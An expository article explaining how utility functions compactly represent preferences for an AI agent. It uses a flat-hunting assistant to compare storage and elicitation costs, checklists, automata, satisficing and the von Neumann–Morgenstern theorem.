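# Utility functions as a compact way for AI agents to store preferences

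## What does it mean for a utility function to represent preferences?

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. "Utility" here means how desirable an option is by the agent's own standards, not how useful or pleasant it is. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, traces the theory of risky choice built on this idea to Bernoulli in 1738, and adds that it found little favour with modern economists until the 1950s.

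An artificial agent that chooses on someone's behalf needs a record of that person's preferences that is small enough to store and quick enough to consult. One option is a pairwise table, which lists which of the two options is better for every possible pair. The other is a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent can choose by comparing numbers.

A single goal would be simpler than either a set of preferences or a utility function, but it gives a machine no second choice. University of Toronto computer science slides, *2534 Lecture 2*, give the example of someone who likes coffee best, then orange juice, then tea. The natural goal for a machine serving this person is "get coffee", but that doesn't help if the coffee has run out or would take half an hour to get. A machine that has the person's preferences can get orange juice instead.

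Suppose a program searches for a flat for a tenant. It describes each flat by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony, whether it is near the tenant's work, and whether the landlord allows pets. Ten such features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of flat, and these kinds are the program's options. The program treats two flats with the same ten answers as a single option, even if one has a much better view. So whoever picks the features decides much of what the program can take into account.

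### From comparisons to numbers

The notation A ≽ B means that an agent regards option A as at least as good as option B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference from this relation. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. The agent's preference relation is the full set of these facts over every pair of options.

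Two conditions on the relation matter here:

- **Complete:** for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank every pair, and ties are allowed.
- **Transitive:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must meet either condition, and some preferences that look quite sensible fail one of them.

A function u represents the preference relation when, for every pair of options,

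A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

The "exactly when" is a strong requirement because it applies in both directions. The better option must get the higher number, and two options may share a number only if the agent is indifferent between them, not if it is merely unable to decide. This distinction is easy to miss because some texts start from strict preference and derive indifference from it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) defines indifference as the absence of a strict preference in either direction. Under that definition, a pair that the tenant cannot compare counts as a tie. Decision theorists who want to keep the two cases separate call such a pair incomparable.

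An example with four flats shows when a representing function exists. Suppose the flats differ only in whether they have a balcony and whether they are near work. Flat A has both features, B is only near work, C only has a balcony, and D has neither. The tenant likes A best and D least, and is indifferent between B and C. The tenant therefore strictly prefers A to three of the other flats, B and C to one each, and D to none.

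| Flat | Flats it beats | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | D | 1 |
| C | D | 1 |
| D | none | 0 |

The counts are a utility function because they match the preferences in all six pairs of the four flats. In five pairs, the preferred flat has the higher count, and in the sixth, B and C are tied and have the same count.

This result holds beyond the example. In *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, Voorneveld and Weibull write W(y) for the set of options strictly worse than y. If there are finitely many options, we can count those in W(y). Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, anything strictly worse than y is also strictly worse than x, so W(x) contains all of W(y), and the count for x is at least as high as the count for y. If x is strictly better than y, then W(x) also contains y, which is not in W(y), so the count for x is higher by at least one.

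To prove the other direction, from numbers to preferences, suppose the count for x is at least as high as the count for y. By completeness, either x ≽ y or y is strictly better than x. If y were strictly better, its count would be higher than x's, which contradicts our assumption. So x ≽ y, as the definition requires.

Conversely, any preferences that numbers can represent must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the combined result as a theorem for finite sets of options: a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The 1,024 kinds of flat are a finite set, so the assistant's preferences need to meet only these two conditions. Infinite sets need further conditions, which the economist Gérard Debreu worked out in 1954.

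The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, and the counting recipe finds one, but the recipe needs the whole pairwise table as input. The theorem does not establish whether a particular tenant's function has a short description, because mathematically a list of 1,024 unrelated numbers is as good a utility function as a one-line formula.

### How much the numbers mean

The counts in the table above show only the order of the tenant's preferences, because they came from comparisons alone, and comparisons don't measure the size of a preference. A has 3 and B has 1, but this doesn't mean that the tenant likes A three times as much as B, or that the step from B up to A is twice the step from D up to B. Replacing 3, 1, 1, 0 with 1,000, 7, 7, −40 would leave every comparison the same.

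A utility function read in this way is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. Benavoli and Azzimonti write that if u represents the preferences and g is any increasing function, then g(u) represents them too. Doubling the numbers, cubing them or stretching only the top of the scale therefore leaves the represented preferences unchanged. A change alters them only if it reverses the order of two options, creates a tie or breaks one.

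Ordinal utility is enough when the assistant chooses between flats that are certain to be available, but in flat-hunting they rarely are. The tenant might be able to sign for B today, or wait for A and risk someone else getting it, leaving only D. Waiting is a lottery, a gamble that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The usual way to value a lottery is by its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

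Ordinal numbers are not enough to decide whether to take this gamble, because two functions that rank the flats identically can lead to opposite choices. If the chance of getting A is one half, then by the counts, holding out is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 and signing is worth 1, so the tenant should hold out. But 3, 2, 2, 0 is an equally good ordinal function for the same preferences. With those numbers, holding out is still worth 1.5 but signing is worth 2, so the tenant should sign.

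What is missing is a fact about the tenant, and one can find it by asking about gambles directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, which it credits to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Fix the worst option at 0 and the best at 1. Then vary the chance of the best outcome until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the option in the middle. If the tenant is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a ¾ chance of A and a ¼ chance of D, then B sits three quarters of the way up the scale:

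u(B) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

A function built like this is cardinal, which means that the differences between its numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. Its probability-weighted averages can therefore predict choices between gambles. For this tenant, getting from D to B matters three times as much as getting from B to A, so the tenant would choose B over an even chance of A or D.

Now the only harmless changes to the numbers are those of the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. These set a new zero point and a new unit, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With a = 4 and b = 1, the utilities of flats D, B and A go from 0, ¾, 1 to 1, 4, 5, and the gap from D to B is still three times the gap from B to A. Cubing, which was harmless for an ordinal function, moves B from 0.75 to about 0.42. The tenant's ranking of the flats stays the same, but maximizing expected utility would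 now mean turning down B and holding out for an even chance of A rather than D.

The method assumes that the agent values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions on preferences under which this assumption holds. Gambles are the usual source of cardinal utilities, but Alt gave a construction without them in 1936.

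*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that the ordinalists had argued that economists should give up the idea of utility as a numerical magnitude. If they were right, it made no sense to tell agents to maximise average utility. Ramsey answered that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order in which it ranks outcomes, and that this is enough to make utility cardinal and its averages meaningful.

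Even cardinal utilities have an arbitrary zero, so "twice as good" has no meaning, and they can't be compared across people. Suppose two friends want to share a flat, and both score D at 0, B at ¾ and A at 1. One might love A while the other finds it merely the least bad option, yet their preferences, including those over gambles, would look the same. An assistant that adds their scores to find the best flat for the pair assumes something about how their units compare, and neither friend's preferences can justify that assumption.

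### Where the function is

The definition of representation doesn't specify where the utility function is stored, or require that it be stored at all. The assistant might keep u in memory and, each time it has to choose, compute u for every flat on offer and pick the one with the highest value. The search code doesn't need any information about tenants, so the same program could serve someone else with a different u.

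A different programmer might write the assistant as a few rules. It prefers flats that allow pets, breaks ties by choosing flats near work, and breaks any remaining ties by choosing flats with a balcony. An observer who watched it for a while could give 4 points for allowing pets, 2 for being near work and 1 for a balcony, and the totals would predict every choice except those between flats with equal scores. The program acts as if it maximised this sum, even though it stores no utilities and never computes the sum.

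Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, finds the same divide among decision theorists. "Mentalists" take utilities to be real features of an agent's mind. "Behaviorists", in Lopez-Wild's use of the word, start from the preferences and treat the utility function as a description of them. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic statement of the second view in 1948, claiming only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". Starmer quotes the objection they expected, that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance. They replied that this is irrelevant because the hypothesis should be judged by its predictions.

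In a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, the philosopher James M. Joyce writes, "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure." Joyce treats expected utility theory as a standard that an agent's desires and beliefs should meet, however the agent came by them. The agent meets this standard if a third party who knew its preferences could represent them with a utility function.

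Lopez-Wild cites David Lewis for the stored view. Lewis describes an agent with a probability function and a utility function "to guide him", so he treats the functions as things an agent could store and use. But in the same passage he doubts that any real person could "store and process anything so rich in information" as those two functions. He does find it plausible that someone who had them would behave much as we do.

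An intermediate view is that utilities are real but the agent cannot inspect them, so observers must infer them from outside. Something like this could be true of a trained neural network, where a quantity that works as a utility might be spread over millions of unlabelled parameters.

The distinction matters for storage because a function that the assistant consults takes up memory and can replace a much larger table. A function that an observer attributes to the assistant saves it no memory, although it may give the observer a very short description of what the assistant does. The two can also differ on completeness. Some economists define preference as simply a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that completeness follows automatically from this definition, assuming that the agent always has to choose something. A tenant who cannot compare two flats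 and picks one because the deadline has come will then appear to prefer the one they picked.

Lewis doubted both the storing and the processing, and computer scientists measure the two separately. They measure storage in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so ten bits are enough to identify one of the 1,024 kinds of flat. They measure processing by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, such as the number n of features. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays within a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The number of kinds of flat, 2ⁿ, grows faster than any such power and passes a trillion at forty features. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield such a method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

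## How much does a utility function save over a list of preferences?

The flat-hunting assistant needs a record of how the tenant ranks 1,024 kinds of flat. Suppose for now that the tenant ranks no two kinds equally and that every flat on offer is certain to be available. Suppose also that the ranking follows no pattern, so the tenant's opinion of one kind doesn't help predict their opinion of another. We can then count how many bits each kind of record takes.

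### Counting the bits

A pairwise table has one entry for every pair of options, so n options need n(n−1)/2 entries. This tenant's table has 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776 entries. Without ties, each entry is one bit, set to 1 if the first flat is better and 0 if the second is. The table therefore takes 523,776 bits, or about 65 kilobytes.

A utility function can record the same ranking by giving each flat a whole number, from 0 for the worst to 1,023 for the best. Each number fits in ten bits, so all 1,024 take 10,240 bits, about a fiftieth of the table. The saving grows with the number of options, n, because the table grows with the square of n while the numbers take n × log₂(n) bits. (log₂(n) is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach n, so it is 10 for 1,024.) With a million options, the table has about 500 billion entries, while the numbers fit in 20 million bits.

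A ranked list of the 1,024 flats takes as much space as the utility function. Naming each flat takes ten bits, so listing them all from best to worst takes 10,240 bits. Both store the same information, although the list gives the flat at each position and the utility function gives the position of each flat.

A programmer could make both slightly smaller. There are 1,024 candidates for first place, 1,023 for second, and so on, so there are 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1 possible rankings, written 1,024!. If the programmer numbers these rankings in a fixed order, the assistant only has to store the number of the tenant's ranking. That number takes log₂(1,024!) bits, about 8,769, although the assistant must decode it before using it.

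| Record | Bits for n options | Bits for 1,024 flats |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise table | n(n−1)/2 | 523,776 |
| Utility function, one number per option | n log₂(n) | 10,240 |
| Ranked list | n log₂(n) | 10,240 |
| Number of the ranking among all rankings | log₂(n!) | about 8,769 |

No scheme can do much better for an arbitrary ranking. A record of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible values, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵇ rankings, and there are 1,024! possible rankings, which is slightly more than 2⁸⁷⁶⁹. A scheme can give a few rankings very short codes, but under any scheme, fewer than one ranking in a million can have a code more than 20 bits shorter than 8,769 bits.

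So if the preferences have no pattern and the choices involve no chance, a utility function is much smaller than a pairwise table but no smaller than a ranked list. Allowing ties changes little. It adds a third possible value to each entry in the table and raises the minimum for a ranking from about 8,769 bits to about 9,310. Ten bits per flat are still enough, because tied flats share a number.

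The saving over the table comes from transitivity. Three flats form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible tables. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over D and D over A. With ten flats there are about 35 trillion possible tables but only about 3.6 million rankings, so fewer than one table in nine million is a ranking. An agent with transitive preferences never needs the other tables, and both the ranked list and the numbers save space by leaving them out. Getting far below 8,769 bits requires a pattern in the ranking, such as a fixed bonus for a balcony.

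### Looking up, updating and asking

The three records differ more in how easily the assistant can use them.

| Task | Pairwise table | Ranked list | One number per flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two flats | Read 1 entry | Read about 342 entries on average | Read 2 numbers |
| Find the best of 30 flats on the market | Read 29 entries | Read about 33 entries on average | Read 30 numbers |
| Add a new kind of flat | Write 1,024 entries | Insert 1 entry and move the rest down | Write 1 number |

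Comparing two flats is slow with a ranked list because the assistant has to read down from the top until it reaches one of them. A programmer would normally fix this by adding an index that gives each flat's position. That index is an ordinal utility function, except that the best flat has the lowest number. So a utility function makes comparison faster even when it saves no space over a list.

To find the best of thirty flats on the market, the assistant can go through them once, comparing each flat with the best so far. This also works with the pairwise table, but only because the preferences are transitive. A flat that loses to an early favourite must also lose to any flat that later beats that favourite, so the assistant never has to go back to it. The ranked list also works well, since the assistant can read from the top and stop at the first flat on the market.

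A new kind of flat needs only one new number. But whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 leave no gap between neighbours, so the programmer should space them out in advance or allow fractions. To place the new flat, the assistant can ask the tenant to compare it with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. There are 1,025 possible places, so eleven questions are enough. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, points out that someone who already knows the place can convey it by comparing the new option with only two others, the ones just above and just below it.

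Getting the ranking from the tenant takes the most work. In the worst case, each answer to "which of these two do you prefer?" rules out no more than half of the rankings that are still possible, so any method needs at least 8,770 questions to rank 1,024 flats. Merge sort, a standard method, comes close to this minimum. It splits the flats into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining flat from each. It needs at most 9,217 questions, compared with 523,776 for asking about every pair. At ten seconds a question, that is about 26 hours instead of 1,455.

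In *Coarse, efficient decision-making*, Mandler (2018) notes that working out preferences over n options takes about n log₂(n) judgements, even if the preferences are consistent, and argues that people save effort by judging features instead. In the paper's example, ten comparisons between genres, kinds of director and kinds of actor replace 276 comparisons between 24 films, although the viewer still has to decide how much each feature counts.

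### Describing an order and learning it from examples

The economist Ariel Rubinstein asked why natural languages have so many words for orderings, such as "better than" or "older than". One reason, according to *Why Are Certain Properties of Binary Relations Relatively More Common* (Rubinstein, 1996), is that it takes few examples to describe an ordering. His later chapter *Choosing the semantic properties of language* illustrates this with a hunter who teaches his son which of two animals to chase when he sees both. If the son knows that his father's preferences form a strict ranking, the father needs only n − 1 examples for n animals. He says that the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on, and the son works out the rest by transitivity. With fewer examples, there would be at least one pair of neighbours in the ranking that the son could not order.

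For 1,024 flats that makes 1,023 examples, far fewer than the 8,770 questions for sorting. The father already knows the ranking and can pick the most informative examples, while the assistant has to find out which comparisons are informative. Even with three animals, a son who can only ask will need three questions for four of the six possible rankings, although his father could have taught him with two examples. The examples don't make the record smaller. If the father gives them in order, each begins with the animal that ended the one before, so he is reciting the ranked list.

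Some structures can be described with fewer examples than a ranking. If the son already knows that three animals form a cycle, he needs only one example, and Rubinstein gives a structure on five animals that takes three examples where a ranking takes four. For large sets, though, no structure needs substantially fewer examples than a ranking. Rubinstein counts only the examples, and leaves out the effort of telling the son what kind of structure to expect and of working out what follows from the examples.

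An observer who doesn't already know that choices are transitive may be unable to infer one comparison even after seeing all the others, as an example of Salant's shows. Suppose there are five options, numbered 1 to 5, and the observer has seen every comparison except the one between 1 and 5. In each, the lower number won. If the observer knows that the choices are transitive, it can infer that 1 beats 5. But the choices could also come from a majority vote of three people. The first ranks the options in numerical order, with 1 as the best. The second has the same ranking except that 5 moves to the top, and the third has the same ranking except that 1 moves to the bottom. This committee agrees with every comparison the observer has seen, but it picks 5 over 1.

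Salant concludes that in the worst case an observer has to see all n(n−1)/2 choices to describe a committee's preferences, or even to verify that they are transitive. The same is true of one person who chooses by a majority of three criteria. The assistant can sort with 9,217 questions because it assumes the tenant's preferences are transitive, so the answers cannot establish that the other half a million preferences fit the ranking.

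An assistant may not need to know the ranking exactly. In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, Kalai (2001) studied how many examples it takes to predict most of an agent's choices, when the agent always picks whichever available option is highest in some fixed ranking. The learner sees a random sample of choices, finds a ranking that fits them all, and uses it to predict new choices from the same source. In the published version, Kalai (2003) proved that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of options, N. The multiple of N depends on how accurate the predictions have to be and how much risk of an unrepresentative sample the learner will accept.

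Kalai also proved that no other class of choice rules is easier to learn in this sense, as long as the class treats all options alike, but others can match the growth rate. Salant showed that a three-member committee's choices can also be predicted from a number of examples proportional to N, even though they may go in cycles. Because an agent can be easy to predict and still have no utility function, learning from few examples is a weaker argument for transitive preferences than the short exact description they allow.

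### Twenty checks for a million grades

Some agents choose with a checklist, an ordered series of yes-or-no properties, instead of comparing options with each other. At each step, the agent removes every option that lacks the property, unless all the remaining options lack it, in which case it keeps them all. The rule-based assistant that puts pets first, then closeness to work, then a balcony uses a checklist with three properties.

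Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) found in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* that such shortcuts are nearly the same as utility maximisation, though psychologists have often contrasted the two. They proved that anyone who uses a checklist chooses as if they had a complete and transitive preference relation. They also proved that the checklist can be very short when there is a finite number of grades, which are groups of options that the agent ranks equally.

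With eight grades, from 1 for the worst to 8 for the best, three properties are enough:

- **First check:** is the grade 5, 6, 7 or 8?
- **Second check:** is the grade 3, 4, 7 or 8?
- **Third check:** is the grade 2, 4, 6 or 8?

Suppose the options have grades 2, 3 and 4. None passes the first check, so all three stay. The second check removes grade 2 and the third removes grade 3, which leaves grade 4, the best. Each additional check doubles the number of grades the list can separate, so k checks can separate 2ᵏ grades, and 20 checks can separate 1,048,576.

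These checks are the binary digits of a utility function. If the grades are numbered from 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 8 and written in binary, from 000 to 111, an option passes each check when the corresponding digit of its grade is 1. Mandler and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that every checklist has a matching utility function. They give an option ⅓ for passing the first check, ⅑ for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on, so each check outweighs all the later ones together.

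Yes-or-no digits are also the most efficient kind, under a mild condition. *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage* (Mandler, 2016) compares yes-or-no checks with checks that sort options into three or more categories. Two yes-or-no checks make as many distinctions as one check with four categories, so they are more efficient if the four-way check takes more resources than both together. When a condition of this kind holds for every number of categories, yes-or-no checks are the most efficient way to make choices, and bits are the most efficient way to store a whole number. *Rational agents are the quickest* (Mandler, 2015) shows that complete and transitive preferences are the only ones that never need more than the minimum number of criteria, however coarse the criteria have to be.

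The twenty checks are a count of steps and don't reduce the storage needed. If the tenant's ranking has no pattern, each check corresponds to an arbitrary set of flats, and the assistant needs one bit per flat to record which flats belong to it. Ten checks on 1,024 flats then take 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 bits, exactly as much as the utility function. A checklist takes up little space only when the assistant can observe its properties directly, such as whether a flat has a balcony. Mandler and colleagues observe that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use, because its properties may group options that people don't naturally see as alike.

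### Memory during the choice

An agent also needs working memory while it goes through its options. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, measures this with an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a list of options in order and cannot go back. After each option, it either stops and chooses, or moves to a state and reads on. If it reaches the end of the list, it has to choose one of the options it has read. Its current state is its only record of the earlier options, though it can also use the option it is currently reading.

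Take three flats that the tenant ranks A, then B, then D. An automaton that always chooses the best flat on the list needs two states:

| State | On reading A | On reading B | On reading D | If the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stop and choose A | Move to "B seen" | Stay | Choose the flat just read |
| B seen | Stop and choose A | Stay | Stay | Choose A if just read, otherwise B |

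On the list D, B, D, the automaton stays in the start state after the first flat, moves to "B seen" after the second, and chooses B when the list ends after the third. No flat is better than A, so the automaton can stop as soon as it sees A and needs no state for having seen it.

A single state is too few, because the automaton would be in the same state after reading B as after reading D. Suppose the next and last flat is D. The automaton should choose B from the list B, D, but D from the list D, D. Since it is in the same state and reads the same flat both times, it makes the same choice, which is wrong for one of the lists. The argument works for any two options below the best, with the worst option coming last. Choosing the best of n options therefore takes n − 1 states, or 1,023 for the tenant's flats.

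By Salant's main theorem, any rule that uses fewer states depends on the order of the list. For at least one pair of options, the agent always takes whichever comes first, or always whichever comes last. The proof resembles the argument for three flats. If a rule ignores the order of pairs, the automaton can stop immediately on at most one option, because stopping on two would mean taking whichever came first. It also cannot move to the same state after two different first options. Suppose it did so for a and b, and the rule picks a over b. If it read b in that state, it would choose a, even on a list containing only b twice. So every option except at most one needs its own state.

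Rules that ignore the order of the options but don't pick the highest-ranked one need even more memory. One of Salant's examples is a polite guest who always takes the second-best item, and so has to remember both the best and the second-best item so far. Maximising is therefore the simplest way of choosing that doesn't depend on the order in which the options are presented.

The number of states differs from the amount of storage a program needs. Ten bits are enough to record which of 1,023 states the program is in, but the state count leaves out the rule for moving between states. Written out in full, this rule has one entry for every combination of state and flat, or 1,047,552 entries, exactly twice as many as the pairwise table. A program with a utility function can replace all of them with a single instruction to keep the flat with the higher number. Salant acknowledges that the state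 count is a partial measure that leaves out work such as finding the next option to look at.

The high state count also depends on the agent seeing each list only once. Safonov (2023), in *Slow and Easy*, studies an agent that is in no hurry and keeps coming across the same options at random. Suppose that flats differ only in having a balcony and being near work, and that being near work matters more. The agent first checks for a balcony, and almost always rejects a flat without one. It then checks whether the flat is near work, and is even more likely to reject one that isn't. It takes a flat with both features as soon as it sees one, so if there is one on the market, the agent will almost certainly take it before any other flat. If there isn't, the agent will most likely end up with the next best kind.

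This browser never has to remember which flats it has seen. Safonov measures complexity by the number of possible moves between states. For m grades of option, Safonov finds that this number can be as low as 3 × log₂(m), rounded up, which is 30 for 1,024 grades. This requires describing the options by yes-or-no features whose separate scores add up to a utility function for the preferences. If the same options are described less conveniently, the number of moves can grow in proportion to the number of options.

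### Settling for the first good-enough option

One objection is that the assistant doesn't need a full ranking. It could take the first flat that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this rule, called satisficing, in 1955 as an alternative to utility maximisation. The assistant can then store one bit per kind of flat, recording whether it would satisfy the tenant, which takes 1,024 bits instead of 10,240. It can also stop searching before the end of the list. In Salant's model it needs only one state, because it just has to remember that it hasn't stopped yet. Salant proves that no other kind of rule can work with a single state.

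By Salant's theorem, the drawback is that the order of the list matters. If both A and B are good enough, the assistant takes whichever is listed first. This can give a lot of power to whoever writes the list. Salant cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 percent of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. American owned the dominant reservation system. Smaller airlines alleged that American and United were manipulating the order of flights, and the US government later regulated how reservation systems displayed flights.

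How much the tenant loses depends on the lists and on which flats the assistant accepts. Suppose the tenant's cardinal utilities are 1 for A, ¾ for B and 0 for D. Each flat on the list is equally likely to be any of the three, and each has a one in ten chance of being the last. An assistant that always chooses the best flat on the list then averages a utility of about 0.92. One that accepts only A averages 0.90, and one that accepts A or B averages 0.83. The better satisficing rule turns down B because reading on is worth 0.90 on average and B is worth only 0.75. If the lists are shorter, so that each flat has an even chance of being the last, reading on is worth less and the better rule accepts B too. Satisficing then averages 0.70, against 0.725 for always choosing the best.

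Salant also works out the best rule for an agent that has more than one state but too few to maximise. With K states, the agent picks K − 1 options as reference points and remembers only the best one it has seen so far. Each reference point has its own threshold, which is higher for better reference points. The agent takes any other option immediately if it is above the current threshold, and otherwise forgets it. If the list runs out, the agent chooses between the reference point it remembers and the last option. With ten states for 1,024 flats, the assistant would fully rank only nine flats and compare every other flat only with those nine and their thresholds.

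Even the best rule of this kind favours flats near the start of the list, and sometimes the last one. Adding a flat can also leave the tenant worse off, for instance if the new flat is a reference point that raises the threshold above a flat the assistant would otherwise have taken.

Setting these thresholds requires cardinal utilities, because it means weighing a flat available now against the average of what may come later. But the assistant doesn't have to store those utilities, since a programmer who has the tenant's utility function can use it once to calculate the thresholds and build only those into the assistant. Salant's theorem about order, Rubinstein's n − 1 examples, Kalai's learning result and the short checklists require only a complete and transitive ranking, however the agent stores it. They are therefore arguments for having consistent preferences, but not for representing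 them with numbers.

Numbers can still be convenient where only the order matters, because much existing software expects them. Joseph (2008), in *Global Preferential Consistency for the Topological Sorting-Based Maximal Spanning Tree Problem*, starts with an order of preference over the links in a network and looks for a set of links that connects every point without forming a loop. Joseph gives the best link the highest number, the next best a number one lower, and so on, then runs a standard algorithm that maximises the total. Benavoli and Azzimonti similarly point out that fitting a function to data is a routine task in statistics and machine learning, so if a utility function represents someone's choices, a programmer can learn to predict them with existing tools.

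## How can a few numbers settle every choice between gambles?

When every flat is certain to be available, a ranked list stores the tenant's preferences as compactly as a utility function. When availability is uncertain, the assistant also needs to know how the tenant ranks lotteries over flats, and there are far more lotteries than flats.

Russell and Song point out in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, that an agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome still only has to get the order right. Such an assistant would choose flat C over a 99% chance of flat A and a 1% chance of flat D. Most tenants would want it to weigh the 99% against the 1%, and to do that it needs numbers for the flats whose size matters as well as their order.

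### Too many lotteries to list

A second tenant is looking at the same four flats as the first but ranks them without ties, with A first, then B (near work, no balcony), then C (balcony, far from work), then D. A lottery gives each flat a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 100%. If the probabilities are whole percentages, there are 103 × 102 × 101 ÷ 6 = 176,851 possible lotteries. These form about 15.6 billion pairs, so a pairwise table would take up nearly two gigabytes.

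A ranked list of the lotteries would fit in about 2.8 million bits, which is easy to store. But the tenant would have to answer at least 2.8 million questions to produce it, which would take almost eleven months at ten seconds each without a break. With all 1,024 kinds of flat, the number of lotteries has 146 digits, so no computer could store a list of them. If probabilities don't have to be whole percentages, even four flats give infinitely many lotteries.

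### Four conditions on preferences

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern published a proof that two numbers can replace the whole list for this tenant, if the tenant's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as flats. The other two are:

- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.
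- **Continuity:** if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture is worse.

Lopez-Wild explains independence with a biased coin. On heads the tenant gets whichever of P or Q they chose, and on tails they get R regardless. Since R is equally likely either way, it shouldn't affect the choice. Continuity means that no lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. Decision theorists dispute whether a rational agent has to meet all four conditions, but the theorem applies only to agents that do.

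### Turning flats into chances

The proof uses the calibration method described earlier, which assigns 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst, and places the others in between based on answers to questions about gambles.

The argument starts with lotteries that yield only A or D. A 60% chance of A must be better than a 50% chance. The two lotteries differ only in one tenth of the probability, which yields A in the first and D in the second. Independence lets us ignore the other nine tenths, and the tenant prefers A to D.

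Next, the tenant compares B with these lotteries. If the chance of A is high enough, the tenant prefers the lottery, and if it is low enough, the tenant prefers B. Completeness means that the tenant can compare the two at every chance in between, and continuity rules out a sudden jump from preferring B to preferring the lottery. So there is exactly one chance at which the tenant is indifferent. If that chance is 75% for B and 40% for C, then u(B) = 0.75 and u(C) = 0.40.

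The last step is to swap the middle flats out. By independence, a lottery stays equally good if, whenever it would yield B, it yields a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D instead. The same goes for C and its 40% chance. After these swaps the lottery yields only A or D, and its total chance of A is

p(A) × 1 + p(B) × 0.75 + p(C) × 0.40 + p(D) × 0.

This is the lottery's expected utility. We already know that the tenant prefers a higher chance of A to a lower one, so the tenant prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

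Suppose one letting agency offers a place on a waiting list, with a 50% chance of A, a 10% chance of B and a 40% chance of D. Another agency offers a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C.

- **Waiting list:** 0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.575
- **Guarantee:** 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.61

The waiting list is as good as a 57.5% chance of A, and the guarantee is as good as a 61% chance of A, with D otherwise in both cases. So the assistant should take the guarantee, even though it has never asked the tenant about either offer.

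So on this scale a utility is a probability, which is why averaging is the right way to combine utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected economists to find the result suspiciously strong, and replied that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which averaging works. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility meets all four conditions.

### Where the saving comes from

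Each flat between the best and the worst needs one number, so four flats need two numbers and 1,024 need 1,022. This saving comes mainly from independence and is much larger than the previous section's saving over a pairwise table, which came from transitivity.

Completeness and transitivity alone allow any ranking of the 176,851 lotteries in whole percentages, which is why the list needs 2.8 million bits. With all four conditions, the ranking depends only on u(B) and u(C), which we can plot as a point in a square. For any two lotteries, the points at which they tie lie on a straight line, and each lottery is better on one side of it. At most about four million such lines divide the square into few enough pieces that fewer than 50 bits can identify the piece containing the tenant's point. That piece determines how the tenant ranks all the lotteries.

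In practice, the assistant can work with less precise utilities. It can ask the tenant to compare B with a 50% chance of A, then with a 25% or 75% chance depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers locate u(B) to within one percentage point, and fourteen are enough for both flats. If both utilities are off by a full point, the gap between the two agencies' offers changes by at most 0.9 points. The actual gap is 3.5 points, so the assistant still chooses correctly. Errors of this size can change only close decisions, where the wrong choice is no worse for the tenant than a two-point drop in the chance of A.

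Once the assistant knows the best and worst of the 1,024 kinds of flat, this takes 7,154 answers. That is fewer than the 9,217 that merge sort might need to rank them, but at this precision many flats will share a number.

### Can a program find the numbers?

The proof shows that each outcome has an indifference point, but Lopez-Wild points out that it doesn't provide a way to compute one. With finitely many flats, a program can approximate each point as closely as needed by asking more questions. But if outcomes vary continuously, as rent can, there are infinitely many of them, and the assistant cannot ask about them one at a time.

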